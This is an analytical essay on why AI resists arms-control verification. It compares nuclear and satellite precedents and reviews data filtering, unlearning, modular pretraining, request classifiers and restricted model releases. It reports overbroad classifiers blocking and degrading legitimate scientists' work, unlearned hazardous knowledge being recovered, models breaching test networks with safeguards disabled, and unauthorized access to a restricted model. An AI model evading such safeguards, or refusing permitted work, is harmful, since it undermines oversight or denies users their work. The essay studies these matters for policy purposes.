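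The disagreement arises largely because Dasdan asks what the material is, while Vaynman and Volpe ask what the plant is for. Inspectors can measure a sample's enrichment, but that does not tell them whether the owner will later use the same centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium. Each view is right about its own question, though calling even the material "separable" is generous, since ordinary power reactors also make plutonium.

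Nuclear inspections depend on both a narrow technology and a measurable difference between civilian and weapons material. Because the technology is narrow, governments are willing to let inspectors in, and the composition of the material helps the inspectors tell civilian from military use. Without such a difference, access may achieve little. After the First World War, the Allies sent inspectors into German factories to separate general machinery from machinery for making arms. Vaynman and Volpe recount that the inspectors often could not do so, because many machines served both purposes. One company, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the cover of railway work.

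An AI model resembles those machines more than it resembles uranium, because inspectors cannot tell its owner's purpose from its weights. Even if AI were as narrow as nuclear technology, they would need to monitor how people used the models as well as inspect the data centres. But Dasdan goes too far in calling AI "completely inseparable", because some military AI is easy to identify, such as a guidance system inside a missile.

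### Anti-satellite weapons and the dead zone

Space technology was once easy to control. The satellites of the late 1950s and 1960s did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence agencies were confident they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no inspections because American officials thought their own intelligence would be enough.

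During the 1970s satellites spread into navigation, precision strikes and, increasingly, commerce. Spacecraft also became better at manoeuvring and docking, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The Americans replied that it was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might disclose information at an "unacceptable risk" to the United States.

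The best evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is that the United States and the Soviet Union reached other arms agreements in the same period. They signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, while the first anti-satellite talks were stalling, and in 1987 they accepted intrusive inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. General hostility between them therefore cannot fully explain why the anti-satellite talks failed.

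But Vaynman and Volpe isolate the effect of technology by assuming all else is equal, and here it was not. According to an account in War on the Rocks, the US government was torn between keeping space a sanctuary and developing anti-satellite weapons. A government that wants to keep a weapon has a motive to call a ban unverifiable. In 1983 the Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigned for arms control, argued that a moratorium on testing was still possible, though more advanced weapons might soon rule out any limits. Outsiders can see a test against a satellite much more easily than they can judge what a docking spacecraft is for. A ban on tests alone might therefore have avoided part of the problem the administration described.

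Vaynman and Volpe also place AI in the dead zone. They expect signs of a system's military purpose to be deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Governments would refuse that access because AI will be part of so many other military and commercial systems. They therefore suggest that states regulate one another's behaviour instead of what they possess. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same two dimensions and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

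This forecast goes beyond their data, because all 24 technologies are weapons or vehicles that carry weapons. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out components and enabling technologies such as semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers. In a quick rating of such technologies, most were hard to distinguish and pervasive, and no arms control agreement limits them. But Vaynman and Volpe warn that including them would exaggerate the effect of technology, because states have had little reason to limit them. The same warning should apply to AI, which is also an enabling technology. So far, the lack of a treaty on AI may be due as much to governments' reluctance to limit it as to the difficulty of inspection.

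AI also relies on hardware, which is easier to see than software. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the chip clusters used to train advanced models are physical installations with large power supplies, which makes them promising targets for monitoring. But one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking a training run there could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Better analytical tools don't solve this, in Daley's view, because they can extract more secrets from the same data. Visible hardware therefore helps much more with detection than with protecting secrets during an inspection.

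### Hickey's proposals for recognisable military AI

The civilian and military uses of a technology can become easier to distinguish. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and missiles had moved into silos. American intelligence could then tell the two programmes apart, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections.

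Hickey looks for similar opportunities in AI. A model that raises civilian productivity also strengthens armed forces, so states will want to spread it through their economies while worrying about rivals that do the same. Hickey calls this the "GPT dilemma", after "general-purpose technology", and adapts Vaynman and Volpe's approach by rating how distinguishable AI is at each stage of its development and use:

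| Stage | How easily outsiders can tell the uses apart | Some of Hickey's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for compute | Track compute; share information between companies and between governments |
| Capabilities | Falls as models become more general and more expert, and when their abilities are uncertain | Test models for specific military skills; share the less sensitive results |
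| Use cases | High for hardware, medium for software | Limit weapons platforms; assess systems jointly; enforce rules against misuse |
| Deployment | Rises if military and civilian systems specialise, falls if civilian advances carry over | Agree red lines; share testing practices; set rules for companies' military work |

For the last of these stages, Hickey suggests looking at the ratio of military to civilian progress. If a 10% gain in civilian ability brings a gain of nearly 10% in military ability, a rival has to treat civilian progress as military progress. He judged the ratio to be low in July 2024 because models were still too unreliable for many military tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, which makes his judgment less reassuring.

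Several proposals draw on the INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Inspectors counted the missiles, checked serial numbers and watched their destruction. For AI, Hickey suggests a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after an agreement that allowed unarmed surveillance flights. States would test one another's models and try to provoke dangerous behaviour from them. He also thinks AI could help verify agreements by sifting satellite images and sensor data, though he says this needs much more research.

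Missiles are much easier to inspect than models. Hickey concedes that inspectors would find it hard to confirm which model a weapon was using, because the weapon's owner can easily change the software. A state could let others test one model and give its army another. Even a test of the model the army actually uses would show only what it can do, and a strong general-purpose model would do well at both civilian and military tasks.

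*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an agreement might cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. These numerical limits would give inspectors something to measure, as enrichment levels do. But they are meant to hold back AI research regardless of who does it, so a hospital that wanted a model to write software would be restricted just as an army would.

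Limits on weapons platforms are the most practical of Hickey's ideas, because outsiders can see the hardware. He cites the American Aegis missile defence system, which can intercept short- and medium-range missiles but would do little against Russia's long-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American decision to rely on it, which Hickey takes as evidence that a narrow system can signal a narrow purpose. But after the United States installed a land-based version in Romania, Russia complained that its launchers could also fire cruise missiles, which would breach the INF Treaty. Limits on platforms would also miss coercive uses that need no weapon, such as a police force sorting citizens' messages with a general-purpose model on an ordinary server.

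## Why one AI model serves both civilian and coercive ends

A police force can use an ordinary commercial model to sort citizens' messages because a general-purpose model needs no separate training for police work. Ten years ago, an agency that wanted software to flag political dissent had to collect thousands of messages, pay people to label each one, and train a program on the labels. This took weeks or months, and anyone who found the labelled messages could tell what the program was for. Today the agency can describe what it wants in a sentence, so it avoids the delay and leaves no labelled messages to reveal its purpose.

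### How general skills acquire a purpose

The skills a model acquires in pretraining carry over between uses because the same skill helps it predict many kinds of text. To continue an angry letter, for example, the network has to identify who is angry, about what and how strongly. The training text contains a vast number of such letters, to landlords, airlines and governments, and the weights cannot store them all word for word. Adjusting the weights to recognise anger in general reduces the prediction error on all of them, so the resulting skill is not specific to any one recipient. Programming, planning and translation skills develop in much the same way, as does image analysis in models trained on pictures.

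Users and developers can put these skills to a particular use without changing the model's weights. A user states the purpose in an instruction, and developers can add data that was not used in training, such as a company's sales records or a police file. If they also connect the model to a tool such as a database search, software feeds each result back so that the model can produce the next command.

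Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that bomb materials produce signatures inspectors can detect from tiny traces. A new instruction to an AI model leaves at most a log entry on a computer belonging to whoever runs the model.

Changing an AI model's instructions takes minutes, while the small enrichment plant described earlier would need nine days to make enough material for a bomb from uranium enriched to 60%, and four months from reactor fuel. But large organisations take much longer to adopt AI than to re-instruct it. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's internal AI platform. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it went live on 31 August, after months of security testing. The wait of nearly seven months was longer than the enrichment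 plant would take with reactor fuel. However, the slow part is the first approval. Once a model is in place, any user can give it a different task in minutes, whereas a state that has made its bomb material still has to build the bomb.

### Sorting complaints and sorting dissent

Suppose a phone company receives 100,000 messages a day. A clerk who spends half a minute on each can sort about a thousand in a working day, so the company would need about a hundred clerks. Instead, it writes a short program that sends each message, with an instruction, to a general-purpose model. The model returns a topic, an urgency score and a one-line summary. The program ranks the results and passes the most urgent to staff.

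An interior ministry could use the same program to look for critics of the government:

| Part of the system | Customer complaints | Citizens' dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Emails and chats sent to the company | Social media posts, or private messages obtained from a network operator |
| Instruction | Name the topic and rate the urgency from 1 to 5 | Name the topic and rate the hostility to the government from 1 to 5 |
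| Who acts on the output | Customer service staff | Police |
| Program that feeds in messages and ranks results | Same | Same |
| Weights | Same | Same |

An engineer could change the instruction in a minute. Getting hold of the messages might take much longer, unless the ministry already has them.

Sometimes even the instruction can stay the same. A city council looking for corrupt officials might ask a model to pick out complaints about named officials and rank them by seriousness. If the council gives the list to the police, they have a ranking of the officials' critics. An inspector who examined the weights, the program and the instruction could not tell which use was happening without tracing the list to the people who acted on it. Training the model to decline requests about dissent would not prevent this use either, because the request never mentions dissent.

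Models' mistakes with irony and slang are less of a barrier to coercive uses than to civilian ones. A company that misfiles complaints soon hears about it from its customers, but people whom the police have wrongly flagged as hostile may not know it, or may be afraid to object. A ministry that does not mind harming innocent people can therefore use a less accurate system than a phone company would accept.

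### Offensive skill from general coding ability

Some of the best evidence that general skills carry over to coercive uses comes from computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe Anthropic's tests of a general-purpose model that found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. The researchers essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability in a program, as a programmer trying to make the program safer would.

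A month earlier, defence and attack had still looked partly separate. Anthropic had described its Opus 4.6 model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. When the researchers had it try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. A model can therefore become good at defence before attack, but here the separation lasted only until the next big improvement in general ability.

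Outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic trained for, and ordinary programming exercises may include some security work. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar view after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute sees offensive skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of better autonomy and programming.

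The institute's own tests show how fast the skill has grown. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and it did so in three of ten attempts, as the AI Security Institute reported. The institute then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In the results published on 1 December, in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

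| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same results. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that used real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

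Even a successful break-in does not show a coercive purpose. Companies pay security firms to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, and a model could do that job using the same steps as a criminal. The difference is whether the network's owner agreed. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can at least ask for proof of consent, or restrict who gets the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Nobody can enforce either check on an open-weight model. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months on the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The gap had narrowed by July 2026, though the institute cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

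### General-purpose models in the American military

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok the following August. Fortune (2026) reported that the platform had 1.7 million users by then, in a workforce of 3 million. In late September, Graham (2026) reported that it had more than 2 million users in one week.

These numbers show how far AI has spread through the armed forces, but they are weak evidence of coercive use. ChatGPT is approved on the platform only for unclassified work, much of which is probably the kind any large employer does. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, warns against dismissing such uses as mere office productivity, because supply and maintenance shape what an army can do. The US Defense Logistics Agency alone cites more than 200 uses of AI. Still,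 some military uses, such as editing a leave request with Gemini, involve no coercion.

US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Olson notes that the same model can draft a marketing email or suggest a quick dinner.

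Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the parts fit together. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar and documents in one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, often trained for one narrow task, mark possible targets on the images. The language model lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English, searches thousands of these detections for patterns and helps develop courses of action. An officer can then compare the available aircraft or missiles and order a strike from the same screen. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds but that humans always make the final decision to fire, RTÉ reported.

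According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before the system existed. It is unclear how much of this came from the general-purpose model. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting unit from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. But Palantir only announced that it was bringing Claude to classified networks in November 2024, so most of the reduction in staff must have come from combining the data and from computer vision. The one specific figure for language models is a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, and it comes from an unnamed official quoted in a book. The evidence suggests that a model which also writes marketing emails is useful in targeting, but does not show that it is indispensable.

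### Surveillance, censorship and police paperwork

Much of what outsiders know about repressive uses of general-purpose models comes from companies' reports of misuse by their own customers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes ChatGPT users who appeared to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One asked for project plans and promotional material for a tool that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people classed as "high-risk" and linked to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Neither user had ChatGPT do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built either system. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes further accounts, probably from China, that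 later used ChatGPT to help design social media monitoring systems, edit work reports and draw political cartoons.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but the same user had it edit regular status reports on what the police called "cyber special operations", an effort to silence critics in China and abroad. The reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. Tactics included forging documents and impersonating American officials to intimidate people.

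ChatGPT refused to help with the plan but edited the status reports. Editing a status report is ordinary office work, and much the same whether the report covers road repairs or the harassment of dissidents. OpenAI learned of the operation from the user's prompts, found online activity consistent with some of the tactics, and banned the account. If the user had run an open-weight model for the editing too, OpenAI would have had no evidence to find.

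Threat reports are limited evidence because they cover only people who use an American company's service and get caught. OpenAI says its 2025 cases reflect individual users rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. The Chinese state also has its own models. *The party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds that the Chinese Communist Party uses language models and other AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads.

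Both sources have a stake in the subject. OpenAI presents its findings as part of a case for "democratic AI", and ASPI receives money from the Australian defence department. Neither has inside access to the Chinese police. Their findings are good evidence that officials use general-purpose models for repression, but they don't reliably measure how much those models have added to what the police could already do.

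### What else coercion needs

No AI model can arrest or bomb anyone by itself. A government also needs sensors and databases to find people, weapons or prisons to threaten them with, and staff who will follow orders. Economists call these complementary assets, because each is worth more when combined with the others. Many of them are easier to see than a change in a model's instructions, so governments might restrain the coercive use of AI by monitoring these assets without restricting the model.

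There is good evidence that the complements to an AI model matter. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that Maven and the organisation around it were more important to American targeting than Claude was. RUSI attributes an American strike on a school in Minab, which killed nearly 200 civilians, to what appears to have been faulty historical data. Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) describes a policing platform in Xinjiang that combines data from cameras, phone scanners and informants to give people risk scores, on which the authorities base detentions. That platform was running years before ChatGPT existed. Even in online propaganda, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, largely because some of the accounts were more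 popular.

The same is true of narrower AI. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes how a drug-discovery model suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. Someone would still have to make them, however, and the article notes that existing controls on chemical weapons limit what anyone could do with the list.

Militaries also build specialised systems, which are easier to recognise. Thousands of labelled pictures of tanks in a vision model's training data make its purpose fairly obvious. Specialised systems are also hard to replace. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said he could not simply switch on other models because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work.

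How well these complements help separate civilian from coercive uses depends on who is using the model and for what. They help most when the user lacks them. A militia with a copy of an open-weight model still has no air force, and other countries would notice if it tried to acquire one. An established government already has an army and a police force, usually lawfully. If AI lets its officers find ten times as many targets in a day, outsiders who count its aircraft will see no change. Limits on weapons still cap the damage, but they do not show how much more use a government is getting from the weapons it has.

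Surveillance is harder to separate from civilian use because many of the records and systems it relies on are civilian. Cities install cameras to manage traffic, airlines keep bookings to fly people, and phone companies store messages to deliver them. The proposal to track Uyghurs needed only two sets of records, both of a kind that modern states already have. Building a camera network takes years and anyone can see it, but connecting the finished network to a model may be visible only to the people who run it. In nuclear terms, a country with such records and cameras has latency, whether or not it meant to. The software that links these parts can also be dual-use. Palantir also sells commercial customers the layer that connects language models to Maven, and CSIS reports that these customers can choose models from a catalogue.

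Among coercive uses of AI, cyberattacks require the least besides the model itself. The attacker needs a model without working safeguards, some computing power and a connection to the target. Attacks on well-defended networks may still need experts, but they don't need anything like a missile silo or a camera network. Outsiders can therefore do little to separate cyberattacks from civilian uses except control access to the most capable models or monitor what people do with them.

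People may be the most important complement, and AI reduces the need for them. A large staff restrains a government because its members can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. They can also give an operation away, as happened when a member of the Chinese operation used a foreign chatbot for paperwork. When 20 people can do the work of 2,000, far fewer can obstruct or expose it. The labor saved so far is in analysis and clerical work. Detaining people still takes police officers and guards, so a government that wants to jail large numbers of critics needs many people to cooperate, even if it needs only a few to draw up the list.

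## Removing abilities from a model and restricting who may use it

General-purpose models have no built-in boundary between civilian and coercive uses, but developers can try to add one in two ways. They can change the weights so that the model lacks a dangerous ability no matter who runs it, or they can leave the ability in and restrict who may use the model. Changing the weights is more like using reactor fuel that cannot explode, because the change stays with the model after release. Access restrictions work only while the developer keeps the weights private.

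### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning a subject is to remove it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology relevant to weapons. They used a language model to list technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A simple program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The stricter version of the filter dropped all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents meant for the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

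The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. It tested the models on WMDP, a public set of questions whose answers are harmless but are associated with knowledge of weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test where they could not compare the possible answers. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach the missing biology back through 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). The best safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. The effect is a little like denaturing, in that whoever holds the model has to do more work before it becomes dangerous. But the work is modest, since the whole retraining run took 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that a longer run would cost little.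 They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, because WMDP and its documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models did well. A person who already has the right documents gains less from a model, so filtering still protects against amateurs, but it offers little protection against a government with its own biologists and libraries.

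Anthropic got a weaker result in its own experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored each training document for dangerous content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. The filtered model answered 30.8% of the WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered one. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering reduced the model's margin over chance by a third. Performance in other subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly.

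Much of the difficulty is recognising what to remove. Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier, and the one that did best on artificial examples made the filter worse when they added it to the pipeline. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025).

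Filtering out individual words and phrases discards less useful text than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid selected words and phrases from the training process and kept the rest of each document. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by removing medical knowledge and trying to keep knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model had 1.8 billion weights, and an unfiltered model could match its performance on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the training compute. When they removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but the leading models are far larger than any in these experiments.

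Outsiders can't easily tell how much filtering companies do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. No inspector checks their claims the way the IAEA checks declarations of nuclear material.

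### Unlearning

Unlearning modifies a finished model. Developers collect examples of the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep, then adjust the weights until the model does badly on the first set and about as well as before on the second. One method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Unlearning takes far less computation than training again from scratch, but the knowledge often remains in the model.

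Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested five methods in two ways that the usual benchmarks leave out. They tried to extract the forgotten knowledge by several means and recorded the best score. They also asked safe, expert-level questions on topics close to the forbidden ones. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model:

| Method | Hazardous biology still recoverable | Safe biology | Hazardous cybersecurity still recoverable | Safe cybersecurity |
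|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 69% | 100% | 44% | 97% |
| RMU | 28% | 26% | 27% | 25% |
| ELM | 49% | 48% | 33% | 38% |
| NPO | 54% | 36% | 42% | 77% |
| simNPO | 60% | 29% | 39% | 35% |
| OrthoGrad | 62% | 38% | 40% | 57% |

RMU removed the most hazardous knowledge of any method, but it also removed nearly all the safe expertise. NPO preserved most of the safe cybersecurity knowledge, but the model could still answer almost as many hazardous questions as before. No method removed the hazardous knowledge while keeping the safe expertise. Standard tests would have missed much of this. When asked directly, the simNPO model answered only 26% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, which looks like success, but further questioning showed that it still had hazardous knowledge.

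The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.2 wrote the safe questions and a human expert checked only those on cybersecurity, but a few faulty questions could not account for drops this large. RMU did less damage to the second model, Zephyr-7B, which kept 47% of its safe biology knowledge.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A newer approach lets the model learn a dangerous subject but keeps that knowledge in one part of the network. Shilov and colleagues set aside a small part of a network for biology and trained the model on English Wikipedia. When a text was labelled as biology, training adjusted only that part. When a text was clearly about something else, training switched the part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. Texts that were hard to classify trained the whole network. After training, the researchers set the biology part's weights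 to zero.

With this method, learning everything else took about 6% more compute. Restoring the lost biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining, as much as after strict filtering and seven times as much as after RMU. The method is also less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is. Once the biology part of the model has begun to specialise, it absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology texts.

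*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four subjects at once. The model had a separate module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Because each module can be on or off, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. In a model with 800 million weights, deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as never training on that subject.

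When the researchers left half the training data unlabelled, deleting a module removed more of the model's ability in the target subject than filtering the data did. The model with the deleted module handled that subject about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model matched one 85% of the way through.

A developer could in principle give the full model to a vetted laboratory, switch off the virology module for everyone else, and delete that module before publishing the weights. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from the company that led the work, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the method a promising way to make open-weight models safer in July 2026. Anthropic has not applied it to any production model and is not sure it ever will, according to the company's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in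 AI models*.

The largest model tested had 5 billion weights. The gap in performance between having the module on and having it off grew with model size, but only when measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, bigger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack.

### Why this works for pathogens and not for programming

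Instructions for handling a dangerous pathogen consist of particular facts found in a small share of documents, which few people need. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked for them when other researchers had disappointing results filtering out toxic language. A model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, without precise knowledge. In this respect, programming, persuasion and analysis are more like rudeness than virology. A model learns to persuade from advertisements, sermons, court judgments and letters to the council, and no filter could remove all of these and leave a useful model.

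Programming is the hardest case for removing abilities because the same skill is both harmful and useful. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to work out what the code does, as opposed to what its author intended. It needs the same understanding to repair the flaw or write sound code. Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws came from general improvement, so there was no separate hacking training to leave out.

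In the experiment by Roland and colleagues, the cybersecurity module learned from scientific papers about security, while ordinary program code in many languages stayed in the main training data. The researchers measured how well the model predicted more such papers, so their results don't show whether it found fewer flaws in software. They also acknowledge that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a desirable one when the two overlap heavily.

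Changing a model's weights can help separate civilian from coercive uses in a few areas where the danger comes from specialist knowledge, above all biological and chemical weapons. Those areas are very important for public safety, but they account for very little government coercion. A ministry that sorts messages for dissent or an army that picks targets needs a model that can read, search and summarise, and civilian users need those same abilities.

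### Screening requests

If a useful ability has to stay in the model, the developer can try to control how people use it. The simplest measure is to train the model to decline some requests. Most large developers also use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that score how likely each request and answer is to involve a forbidden subject. If a score is above a set threshold, the service blocks the answer, passes the request to a weaker model or alerts staff.

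Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier stops will be harmless. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier stops 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it would stop 99 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Raising the threshold for stopping a request would block fewer honest users but let more harmful requests through. Inspectors at a reprocessing plant face a similar tradeoff between false alarms and missed thefts.

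Classifiers can work well on a narrow subject. In tests that Anthropic published in early 2025, they reduced the share of successful attempts to get forbidden answers out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though the system needed about 24% more computation. Those classifiers focused on weapons of mass destruction, a subject on which few people have an innocent reason to ask for details.

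Restrictions interfere more with harmless use when the forbidden topics are close to everyday work. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which redirects requests on certain risky topics to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that harmless requests were sometimes redirected too. The company said it had started with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the release.

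The burden of the safeguards falls mostly on scientists and security engineers, who have the best reasons to ask about biology or computer security. An average over all sessions hides this because most people never ask about these subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing, which took it from second place to 94th. On a test of longer practical tasks, the model completed 22.8% of those it handled itself and 17.6% of those where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8.

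### The Mythos Preview release

When a developer can't tell good requests from bad ones reliably enough, it can instead decide which customers to trust. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic withheld it from the public because of one skill, finding flaws in software. It gave a group of partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (Bloomberg, 2026).

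The restriction failed in a small way on the first day, when a group from a private online channel got into the model without permission (The Next Web, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*). Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group was still using the model about two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had found no sign of damage to its core systems. The weights did not leak, so the company could still shut the intruders out. But each trusted organisation brings its own staff and suppliers, few of whom the developer has vetted.

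About 50 partners had access at first, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. It said that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools eventually, but that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

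Anthropic still released Fable 5 to the public later that month, with the cautious safeguards described above, and kept a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for vetted users. The current models are divided in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the less restricted version through separate verification programmes. The public and restricted products therefore differ only in their permissions and filters, and an inspector who examined the weights would find no difference.

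On some tasks, the difference is now small for users too. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The safeguards caused the gap.

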